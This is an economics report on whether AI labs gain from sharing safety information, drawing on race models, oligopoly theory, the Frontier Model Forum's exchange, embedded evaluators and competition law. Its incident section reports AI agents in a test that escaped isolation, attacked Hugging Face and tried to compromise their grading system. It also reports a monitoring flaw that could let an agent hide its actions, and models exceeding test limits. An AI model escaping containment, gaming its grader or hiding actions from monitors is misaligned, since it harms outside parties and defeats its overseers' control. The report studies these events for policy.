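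However, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. If the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races for a year while its rival keeps pace with the threshold gains a lead of half a year's work at top speed, which the rival may never make up. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the risk of disaster is moderate, the firms can keep pace with the threshold only if the lag between building and deploying a model is short enough.

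In an example with invented numbers, a year's work at top speed multiplies a firm's own profit by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 61 per cent. The firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, and the risk of disaster is constant above the threshold. If that risk is 2 per cent a year, restraint fails however short the lag. Restraint can survive a lag of up to seven months if the risk is 5 per cent, and a little over three years if it is 20 per cent. Restraint is easier to sustain when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that races has more to lose.

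Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company. Most of Armstrong and colleagues' cases imply the opposite. Knowing rivals' capabilities can make firms more reckless in a one-off race, but firms that can observe each other's progress over time can check that their rivals are holding back. This doesn't guarantee restraint, because it is also an equilibrium at every lag for both firms to race.

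*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop for good but cannot slow down. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is too long on average, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Shorter delays in learning that a rival has stopped can also do harm when firms don't trust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the firms can still coordinate on stopping immediately if the average delay is more than 2.3 units of time. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3, both race until disaster in every equilibrium, because each loses little by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below 0.56, a rival learns that a firm has stopped soon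 enough for the firm to gain by stopping first.

Other recent models change something besides what rivals know. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) shows that dividing an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Rivals can also share know-how, which is different from revealing how capable they are. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions neither side gains by breaking it, so no outside authority has to enforce it.

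### How a race differs from a market

Safety in an AI race works much like price in a market. A café that cuts its price wins customers but earns less on each. Similarly, a team that cuts safety is more likely to win the race but also more likely to destroy the prize if it wins. Safety levels, like the prices of substitute products, are strategic complements, meaning that a cut by one competitor gives the others a reason to cut too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes this effect among AI companies, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same argument to firms in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

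The formulas of Emery-Xu and colleagues give the size of the response. For each unit by which its rival cuts safety, a state with probability P of winning does best to cut its own by

P + (1 − η)(1 − P)

At η = 1 and even odds, a state therefore matches half of a small cut by its rival. At η = 0.5 it matches three quarters, because losing to a less careful rival is also worse.

High capability in a race is like a low production cost. Each team has its own capability, so in Raith's terms a rival learns only about the team that discloses. The closest oligopoly result is therefore that firms which set prices and have private costs hurt both themselves and their customers by sharing information about those costs. Sharing also does harm in a race with η = 1 and μ above 1, but it need not when teams are less hostile.

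At η = 1, the race without luck works like a sealed-bid auction in which a team's capability is the value of the prize to it, its score is its bid, and the winner keeps the difference as its safety level. A bidder that knows only its own value bids half of it, but if both values are public, the stronger bidder wins by bidding the weaker one's value. The winner keeps the same amount on average either way, so the two risks are equal at μ = 1. Public information adds risk at μ = 2 only because a team cannot be more than completely safe. A leader with a gap of 1.5 gains nothing from the last 0.5, while one with a gap of 0.1 falls 0.9 short of complete safety.

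With a single prize, the method behind the oligopoly results also fails. Those results depend on quadratic profits, under which information leaves a firm's average action unchanged. In the race with μ = 2 and η = 1, the average safety level is 1 if nobody knows any capability and 0.5 if each team knows its own. Small differences in capability can decide who gets the whole prize, so a team may respond strongly to learning that its rival is slightly ahead and hardly at all to learning that the rival is far ahead. A regulator therefore can't use the table of signs for oligopolies to predict the effect of disclosure in such a race.

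The two bodies of theory do meet in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where one example has firms that set quantities and use their technology to cut costs. Suppose the products are identical, the price is 10 minus total output, and firm 1 can lower its unit cost from 4 to 3. Doing so raises firm 1's profit from 4 to 7.11 if firm 2's unit cost is 4, and from 1.78 to 4 if firm 2's is 2. The rival's progress therefore reduces firm 1's gain from 3.11 to 2.22 but raises it as a percentage of profit from 78 to 125 per cent. A firm that risks its whole profit by advancing cares about the percentage gain, so a rival's progress can encourage it to take more risk, even though quantities are strategic substitutes.

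### What the race models take for granted

In these models, whether disclosure helps or harms depends on enmity, on how much capability matters and on how decisive the race is. Nobody has measured any of these for AI developers. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and suggest judging it by how fast and how certain the participants expect progress to be. When they wrote, they cited surveys in which experts put human-level AI decades away, and they warned policymakers against cutting corners because of hype. Fudenberg and Koh report that by September 2026 the head of Anthropic was publicly calling for slower progress so that safety research could catch up. If that reflects what the labs expect, the race now looks more decisive by that measure, which makes publishing capabilities more likely to do harm.

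Armstrong and colleagues also assume that one team wins everything, that dropping precautions always makes a team faster, and that teams know how likely each safety level is to end in disaster. But AI companies have sold competing models for years, which looks more like a market than a race with one winner. Their precautions may also help them sell those models, or slow them down much less than Armstrong and colleagues assume. Fudenberg and Koh's models are more realistic in that firms earn profits throughout the race, but both firms still know how the risk of disaster grows as the technology advances.

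Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind pushes participants towards unsafe development. This fits the prediction that weaker teams take fewer precautions, and it casts some doubt on the hope that a laggard will become more cautious once it knows its position. In the model without luck, a reckless laggard does no harm because it can't win and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but real laggards release their models too.

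The models also take what each team may know as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave states that choose whether to disclose for future work, so their theory doesn't address whether a state would share voluntarily, as the oligopoly results do for firms. In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, and Fudenberg and their colleagues, one developer's safety findings can't make another's system safer. Either each team must slow down to take its own precautions, or safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do.

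## 2023–2026: what AI labs share and what the theory predicts

Unlike the teams in the race models, actual labs can learn from one another how to make their systems safer. Since 2025 several labs have exchanged information about attacks on their models, and in 2026 some published accounts of accidents and let outside experts examine their work. No published paper appears to apply the oligopoly results to these arrangements. The closest research is on AI races and on companies sharing computer security information.

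### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between labs is the Frontier Model Forum. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), it is an industry nonprofit that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the developer of Claude) founded in 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, as the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers:

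- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone bypass a model's safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden, and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

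The firms taking part are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They may use what they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. In February 2026 the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says this has made members' models safer, but it gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check.

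The agreement is not quite a pooling agreement. Only signatories see the data, but the Frontier Model Forum calls the sharing voluntary and mentions no minimum contribution, so a member may be able to read what the others send while holding back its own. Kirby's contributors-only rule is meant to prevent this. The Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if firms fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. In oligopoly terms, such firms fear a negative rival-information effect.

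That fear is weakest when the information hurts someone outside the group. In April 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models through distillation, training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that many leading Chinese models are cheaper than American ones or free to run.

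Suppose three firms sell identical products and compete on quantity, the price is 10 minus total output, and each has a unit cost of 2. Each earns a profit of 4. If two of them share data that stops the third from copying and so raises its unit cost to 4, those two earn 6.25 each, the third earns 0.25, and the price rises from 4 to 4.50. The two gain by weakening the third, so their cooperation is little evidence that they would share information that strengthened each other. Buyers pay more, but they might gain later if protection from copying leads labs to invest more in new models.

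The Forum's three categories combine kinds of information that economists would separate, because rivals learn different things from them.

| Content | Example | What a rival learns | Relevant theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident data | How AI agents escaped from a test | How dangerous a hazard is that all labs face | A common unknown |
| Capability evaluations | A model's score in a test of hacking | How strong the lab that discloses it is | A private unknown |
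| Safety findings | A cheaper way to detect misuse | How to do something better | Research spillovers |

### Incident data are news about a common hazard

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the best-documented incident, which happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents, roughly 95 per cent of them running an internal research model, when they escaped from their isolated environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers host AI models. They also tried to compromise the system grading them.

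In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own accounts. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the grading worked. Earlier that month, OpenAI (2026) had disclosed two other incidents, in which models exceeded the limits of tests run by outside partners.

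A rival that reads these reports learns about OpenAI's security, but also that its own agents might behave in the same way. To that extent, the reports are signals about an unknown that the labs share. The problem differs from the flour-price and ice-cream-weather examples because much of the harm fell on an outside company, Hugging Face, rather than on OpenAI.

The two-firm market can show what follows from this, using an example made for this report. Suppose each unit that a lab sells causes a known average amount of harm plus θ, which has a variance of 1 as before. A lab bears a share λ of the harm its product causes, through compensation, repairs or lost customers, and other people bear the rest. Each lab has a signal of θ with weight 1/2. For the labs, λθ is then a common cost.

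With quantity competition and identical products, a lab cuts its output by 0.4λ for each unit by which its estimate of θ rises. If the labs pool their signals, it cuts output by λ/3, in response to a better estimate. With price competition and γ = 0.5, let C be the price rise per unit of estimated cost. A price-setter's best price is ¼(2 × its estimate of the cost + the price it expects from its rival), plus a constant. Therefore

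C = ¼(2 + Cg), so C = 2/(4 − g)

which is 0.571 at g = 1/2. With pooled signals C is 2/3.

Expected harm is average harm per unit times average total output, plus the covariance of harm per unit (θ) with total output. Sharing doesn't change either average, so it can reduce expected harm only by making the covariance more negative, so that the labs sell less when their products are more dangerous.

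| | Profit per lab | Covariance of θ with total output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities, γ = 1, signals private | 0.0800λ² | −0.400λ |
| Quantities, γ = 1, signals pooled | 0.0741λ² | −0.444λ |
| Prices, γ = 0.5, signals private | 0.0272λ² | −0.381λ |
| Prices, γ = 0.5, signals pooled | 0.0988λ² | −0.593λ |

Pooling benefits the labs' customers and people outside the market whether the labs set quantities or prices, but only price-setting labs would agree to it. If λ is zero, pooling has no effect, because a lab that bears none of the harm has no reason to act on what it learns.

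Labs that compete on quantity also have only a weak incentive to refuse to pool information when λ is small, because their loss from pooling depends on λ² and the reduction in harm depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, two labs that pool lose 0.00012 together, while the people who bear the other 90 per cent of the harm gain 0.0040, about 34 times as much. A modest payment or rule could be enough to get the labs to pool.

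Making labs bear more of the harm may be as effective as giving them better information. With quantity competition and private signals, raising λ from 0.10 to 0.11 strengthens the covariance about as much as pooling does. With price competition, λ would have to rise to about 0.16 to match the effect of pooling.

If price-setting labs sell close substitutes (γ = 0.9), pooling hurts customers by ending their bargains, as it did when the bakeries pooled their flour forecasts. Customers lose 0.312λ² and outsiders gain 0.298λ(1 − λ), so the two groups together gain overall only if λ is below about 0.49.

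### Publishing alone

Price-setting labs gain from pooling their signals, but neither would publish its signal unilaterally. These are the profits at γ = 0.5, in multiples of λ², with lab 1's first in each pair.

| Price competition, common hazard | Lab 2 conceals | Lab 2 discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab 1 conceals | 0.0272, 0.0272 | 0.1296, 0.0185 |
| Lab 1 discloses | 0.0185, 0.1296 | 0.0988, 0.0988 |

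If only lab 1 discloses, it knows less than lab 2 and, like the bakery that underestimated the price of flour, wins customers when they are most expensive to serve. Labs in this position need an agreement open only to contributors, or at least one that members expect each other to honour. In a voluntary exchange with no minimum contribution, each lab is still tempted to withhold its information.

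OpenAI nevertheless published its report. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI therefore had little chance of keeping the incident quiet, so the episode shows little about what labs do with accidents that only they know about.

An accident at one lab can damage them all, which gives labs another reason to share that the oligopoly models leave out. Holland & Knight describes the Hugging Face attack as a wake-up call for the industry, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited it in September as one of his reasons for asking every lab to slow down.

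Suppose each lab also bears a share κ of the harm that its rival's product causes. This doesn't affect how much it produces, since it can't control its rival's output. But it now gains when its rival is better informed and sells less of a dangerous product. In the quantity example with γ = 1, pooling becomes profitable once κ exceeds about 27 per cent of λ. If the public and regulators blame the whole industry for one lab's accident, even labs that sell identical products have a reason to share.

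Whether the labs would share honestly is less clear. Whether they compete on quantity or price, each gains if its rival overestimates the hazard, because the rival then sells less or charges more. Each also wants customers and regulators to underestimate the hazard. A private exchange among labs would tempt them to exaggerate the danger, and a public report would add a reason to play it down. Reports that outsiders can check, as METR and Redwood Research did with OpenAI's, limit both kinds of distortion.

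An important weakness of the example is that it makes harm proportional to sales. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a model that OpenAI had not released. Selling less would not have prevented the attack, but isolating the test better might have. For accidents like that, the useful part of an incident report is the know-how it gives other labs about running tests.

### Price, computing capacity and release dates

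The predictions of oligopoly theory depend on how firms compete. AI labs post prices for subscriptions and for use by other companies' software, and they can change these prices overnight. This suggests that they compete on price, in which case the theory predicts that sharing information about a hazard they all face is profitable.

But a lab can serve only as many customers as its computers can handle, and data centres take years to build. If chips are scarce, a lab that cuts its price attracts customers it can't serve. Kreps and Scheinkman's result then suggests that the outcome resembles quantity competition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names information about compute (the computing power the company uses) as commercially sensitive. A firm would worry about revealing this if its rivals could plan their own capacity around it.

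With quantity competition, whether pooling raises the labs' expected profits depends on how close their products are and how many labs take part. For two labs with signals like those in the example, it does if γ is below 0.73. For six equal labs, the number in the Forum's exchange, the limit falls to 0.36. Nobody seems to have estimated γ for AI models. It is probably above 0.36 for two general-purpose assistants that write similar emails and code, though habit, price and the trouble of switching keep some customers loyal.

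Labs also compete on release dates, which the oligopoly models leave out. This omission may matter most when news of a hazard arrives, because labs can respond by delaying. After the Hugging Face attack, according to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed development more broadly. A lab that delays gives its rivals time to catch up, so the race models are a better guide here. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when the technology is more dangerous. Pooled evidence that a hazard is serious could therefore help labs hold back together, though evidence that it is mild could make that harder.

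The different kinds of competition probably operate over different periods. Within a month or so, capacity and models are fixed and labs adjust prices. Labs choose capacity over several years and release dates over periods in between. They have kept the Forum's exchange going for more than a year, which is consistent with price competition, but also with differentiated products, a shared reputation, or a wish to look responsible. Because λ is small, the stakes within the market are small too, and any of the other motives could outweigh them.

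### Capability evaluations and who checks them

A capability evaluation mainly gives rivals information about the lab that discloses it. If customers prefer a more capable model at the same price, high capability works like strong private demand, and in the oligopoly models firms gain by revealing strong demand whether they set prices or quantities. If capability lowers a lab's costs, for example because its own models write its software, it works like a low private cost, and firms that set prices would rather hide it. In the race models, news that a rival is close behind can also make a lab cut corners.

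In a market, labs therefore often have a reason to disclose, but they also have a reason to overstate. Ziv's result implies that rivals should ignore claims they can't check. So the value of sharing a capability evaluation depends on who ran the test and what the testers could see and were allowed to publish.

For most of 2026, the labs controlled all of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks of using AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models in those months. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. From July to August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents.

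CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the published text, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any removals.

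That last condition is important. In Jansen's model of selective disclosure, a firm can hide bad news because nobody knows whether it has any. A lab that can delete passages without a trace is in the same position. If the evaluators may say that something is missing, readers can draw conclusions from the omission, which is the first step in unravelling.

Another evaluator, Apollo Research, makes a different criticism of outside testing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes placing evaluators inside the labs, with access like an employee's.

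Amodei proposed such embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would have them too. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes independent outside assessment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

The two labs then carried out their pledges differently.

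| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to what each assessment needs |
| Publication | No prior approval, limited redactions | Redactions of confidential information on request (Apollo's terms) |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports Anthropic's terms, and OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

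Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say this falls short of Altman's promise. Evaluators cannot see OpenAI's internal messaging system, and if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

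The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme does not meet the pledge. He also quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This arrangement lets OpenAI keep facts secret but makes it hard to hide that it is doing so.

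#### What an outside check found

METR's first results from inside Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026 and came from work that began before the embedding programme. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI caused much of the difference.

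METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which readers of the public version alone could not have known.

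In Ziv's model, firms overstate their strength to rivals, but Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. Regulators and investors also read risk reports, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's comparison doesn't establish the reason, and caution about trade secrets could explain the understatement as well as a wish to reassure could. Either way, outside readers needed someone who had seen both versions to tell them about the understatement.

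METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This time METR had the right to tell readers about the removals and to say whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other labs how to go faster.

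McCandlish's argument separates what an evaluation reveals about a lab's position from the know-how it could give rivals. METR published an estimate of Anthropic's position, which rivals can use to judge how close the race is, but Anthropic withheld know-how that would change the rivals' positions. Publishing only the estimate makes sense for a lab that wants credit for openness without helping competitors. Whether it also makes the race safer depends on the conditions in the race models, because news that Anthropic has doubled its pace could discourage rivals or spur them on.

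#### Evaluators who work for several labs

METR has worked with four competing labs and now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. This puts it in the position of a trade association's statistical bureau, which sees each member's figures and shares only totals. Goltsman and Pavlov showed that such a go-between can make firms report more honestly by limiting what each learns about the others.

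AI companies fear that outside evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. At OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood worked under escort on devices that never left the building, and OpenAI's published protocols cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods for assessors. If evaluators leak, a lab that admits them has in effect shared its data with its competitors without receiving theirs.

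Comparing labs also requires common tests. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint effort in September 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. If the body sets common tests, rivals and the public could compare scores directly, which would make honest disclosure more informative and boasting easier to spot.

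Some labs have also promised to disclose information regardless of what their competitors do. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks and to give early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the pledge. This is unilateral disclosure, so Google and Meta can read what the signatories publish and owe nothing in return. A signatory that loses by this arrangement has no contributors-only pool to join instead, so it can protect itself only by disclosing less.

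### Safety findings are know-how

The theorems on information sharing concern signals, which improve a firm's estimate of something it can't change. A safety finding, such as a cheaper way to filter dangerous requests, changes a firm's costs directly, so sharing it makes a rival a stronger competitor. Economists study this with models of research spillovers, the best known of which is in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988).

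In their model, two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete on quantity with identical products. If firm i's research cuts its own unit cost by x_i, it also cuts its rival's by βx_i, where β is the share of a finding that reaches the rival. Suppose the price is 10 minus total output, the unit cost without research is 4, and cutting it by x costs 2x². For a lab, the unit cost would include the monitoring and filtering that each customer requires. Lab i then produces

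q_i = [6 + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3

The rival's research raises a lab's output only if β is above 1/2. Below that, the rival keeps most of the benefit and takes sales away. Choosing x_i to maximise profit gives

x = 6(2 − β) / [18 − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

for each lab, with these results:

| Share of findings that reaches the rival | Research by each lab (x) | Unit cost | Price | Profit per lab |
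| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 | 3.25 | 5.50 | 3.94 |
| Half | 0.57 | 3.14 | 5.43 | 4.57 |
| All | 0.38 | 3.25 | 5.50 | 4.78 |
| All, research chosen jointly | 0.86 | 2.29 | 4.86 | 5.14 |

Sharing everything raises the labs' profits, but customers pay the same price as with no sharing, because each lab does half as much research when its rival gets all of it. When labs choose their research separately, unit costs are lowest if half of each finding reaches the rival. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin found that if β, the share of each finding that reaches rivals, is above 1/2, firms that choose their research jointly but still compete for customers do more research and produce more than firms that choose separately. On this model, labs that exchange safety findings freely should also agree on how much safety research each will do, because an agreement only to share risks replacing research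 with copying.

Labs that already have findings face a simpler choice. Suppose each has cut its unit cost to 3.25 and could fully use the other's work. Ignoring research costs, each earns 5.06 if neither shares. If only one shares its findings, it earns 4.00 and its rival earns 7.56. If they swap, each earns 6.25. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so know-how that makes a rival more competitive should move through reciprocal deals more easily than through publication.

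Sharing safety know-how has an advantage over sharing other kinds, because a lab that suffers from its rivals' accidents gains when they become safer. But methods for understanding and controlling a model can also help make it more capable, and a rival that receives them can use them for either purpose. The Forum tries to separate the two purposes by contract, with a list of nine permitted uses, but this is hard to enforce because nobody outside a lab can see why its engineers adopted a method.

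A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that legal and communications staff might more readily approve sharing safety research with other labs than with the public, because the public relations risk is lower. In the spillover model, however, this approach leaves smaller developers outside the private channel further behind in safety.

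#### Lessons from computer security

Companies faced a similar choice in the late 1990s, when the US government began encouraging industries to set up centres for sharing information about attacks on their computers. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn found that firms that share such information spend less on their own security. Overall security can still rise, because each firm also benefits from what the others learn.

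Suppose two labs would each spend 100 days testing their safeguards if they worked alone, and each can use 40 per cent of what the other learns. If they share, each can stop after about 71 days and be as well protected as before. Customers and outsiders then gain nothing, because the labs keep the whole benefit as lower spending. Gordon and colleagues also found that each firm is tempted to take the others' information and withhold its own, so the arrangement needs some incentive to keep members contributing.

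*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for firms that set prices. In its model, sharing information and investing in security reinforce each other, and the gains are larger when products are closer substitutes. The two models differ partly because security attracts customers in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, while firms in Gordon and colleagues' model care only about avoiding losses from attacks.

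Which model fits AI labs depends on whether customers notice and pay for safety. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files probably cares whether the agent can be hijacked. It has much less reason to pay extra for safeguards against biological weapons, since the victims would mostly be other people. Sharing may therefore encourage labs to work more on jailbreaks that affect their customers but let them work less on catastrophic risks.

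In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an American centre where the government and AI labs would share information about threats to AI systems. FDD reports that in February 2026 a senior cybersecurity official said there was no timeline for setting it up. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is therefore the closest test of the two models so far. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements in members' safety and security, but it gives no figures on how much testing members did before and after they began to share. Those figures would show whether the exchange added to members' own work or replaced some of it.

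## 2023–2026: what the law lets labs share and makes them report

Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another, and newer AI laws require labs to report some accidents to governments. Neither closely follows the economics of information sharing.

### How American courts judge an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or divide up customers as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most other agreements, including agreements to exchange information, under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

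The Supreme Court set the limits on information exchanges in three cases. In American Column (1921), hardwood producers sent their association details of every sale, including the price and the buyer. The association circulated these details to all members, and its analyst urged them to produce less. The Court ruled this illegal. In Maple Flooring (1925), it allowed flooring makers to circulate average costs and figures for past sales, which identified no buyers and also appeared in trade journals. In Container (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed on a price, and prices were falling, but the Court ruled the exchange illegal because it kept prices from falling further.

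The collusion models suggest that exchanges like the box makers' are the most dangerous, because a few firms sold nearly identical goods and each could learn of a rival's secret discount within days.

Later rulings moved a little closer to the economics. In Gypsum (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that exchanging information can make a market more competitive. In Todd v. Exxon (2001), an appeals court said to examine how recent and specific the information is and whether the public can see it. The court also considered how concentrated the market is and how similar the products are, but only to judge whether collusion would be easy.

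### Safe harbours and their withdrawal

In the 1990s the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, told health-care providers when they could survey one another's prices and wages without fear of a lawsuit. A third party had to run the survey, using data more than three months old from at least five providers. No provider could account for more than a quarter of any figure, and the results could not let anyone identify a provider's own data. Firms in other industries adopted the same conditions. The Justice Department withdrew this guidance in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July.

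The three-month rule hurts honest firms more than cartels. Suppose the correlation between one month's demand and the next is 0.8. Demand three months ago then explains only 26 per cent of the variation in today's demand, so the delay removes about three quarters of the information's value for planning. Yet two firms that see each other's sales three months late can still collude if a dollar earned next month is worth at least 81 cents to them today, and few established firms value it less. Requiring firms to share data as totals makes more sense and matches Kühn and Vives's advice to tolerate exchanges of aggregate statistics.

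Separate guidelines from 2000 covered collaboration in general. The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose participants had no more than 20 per cent of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that the guidelines relied on outdated analytical methods and did not reflect later court decisions, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*.

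In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. The Justice Department named algorithmic pricing and data sharing as possible topics, and the FTC set a 24 April deadline for comments. The agencies were still working on the revision on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

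Reviving the 20 per cent limit would do little for AI labs, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together almost certainly exceed it. The limit suits ordinary markets, where customers can turn to firms outside the collaboration, but sharing information about a common hazard protects people outside the labs best when every lab takes part.

### The European guidelines

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, exchanging pricing intentions, planned capacity or demand forecasts can be a restriction "by object", which the Commission can punish without proving any effect on the market. For other exchanges, the Commission considers how old the data is, whether firms share totals or individual figures, whether the data is public, and whether the market is concentrated, stable and transparent. Even a one-way disclosure can break the law, because the Commission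 presumes that a firm that receives a rival's plans without objecting will use them.

The next table compares what American and European authorities consider with what matters in the models.

| Feature | Do authorities consider it? | What happens in the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of the data | Yes | Older data make forecasts worse and cheating harder to spot |
| Totals or individual figures | Yes | Totals often serve competing firms equally well and hinder many cartels |
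| Public or private | Yes | Publication helps buyers who use the data, but also helps sellers watch one another |
| Closeness of products | Only as a sign that collusion is easy | It can decide whether sharing helps firms or the public |
| Price or quantity competition | Rarely | It reverses the effect of shared demand forecasts on consumers |
| Common or private unknown | No | It reverses the effect on consumers when firms set quantities |

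The European rule on demand forecasts treats firms that set prices and firms that set quantities alike. This is defensible because collusion would harm consumers far more than better forecasts could help them, and an authority may not know how the firms compete. A preference for public data is harder to defend when the data are individual firms' prices, since concrete buyers in Denmark paid more after the competition authority published such prices.

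### Do labs need an exemption?

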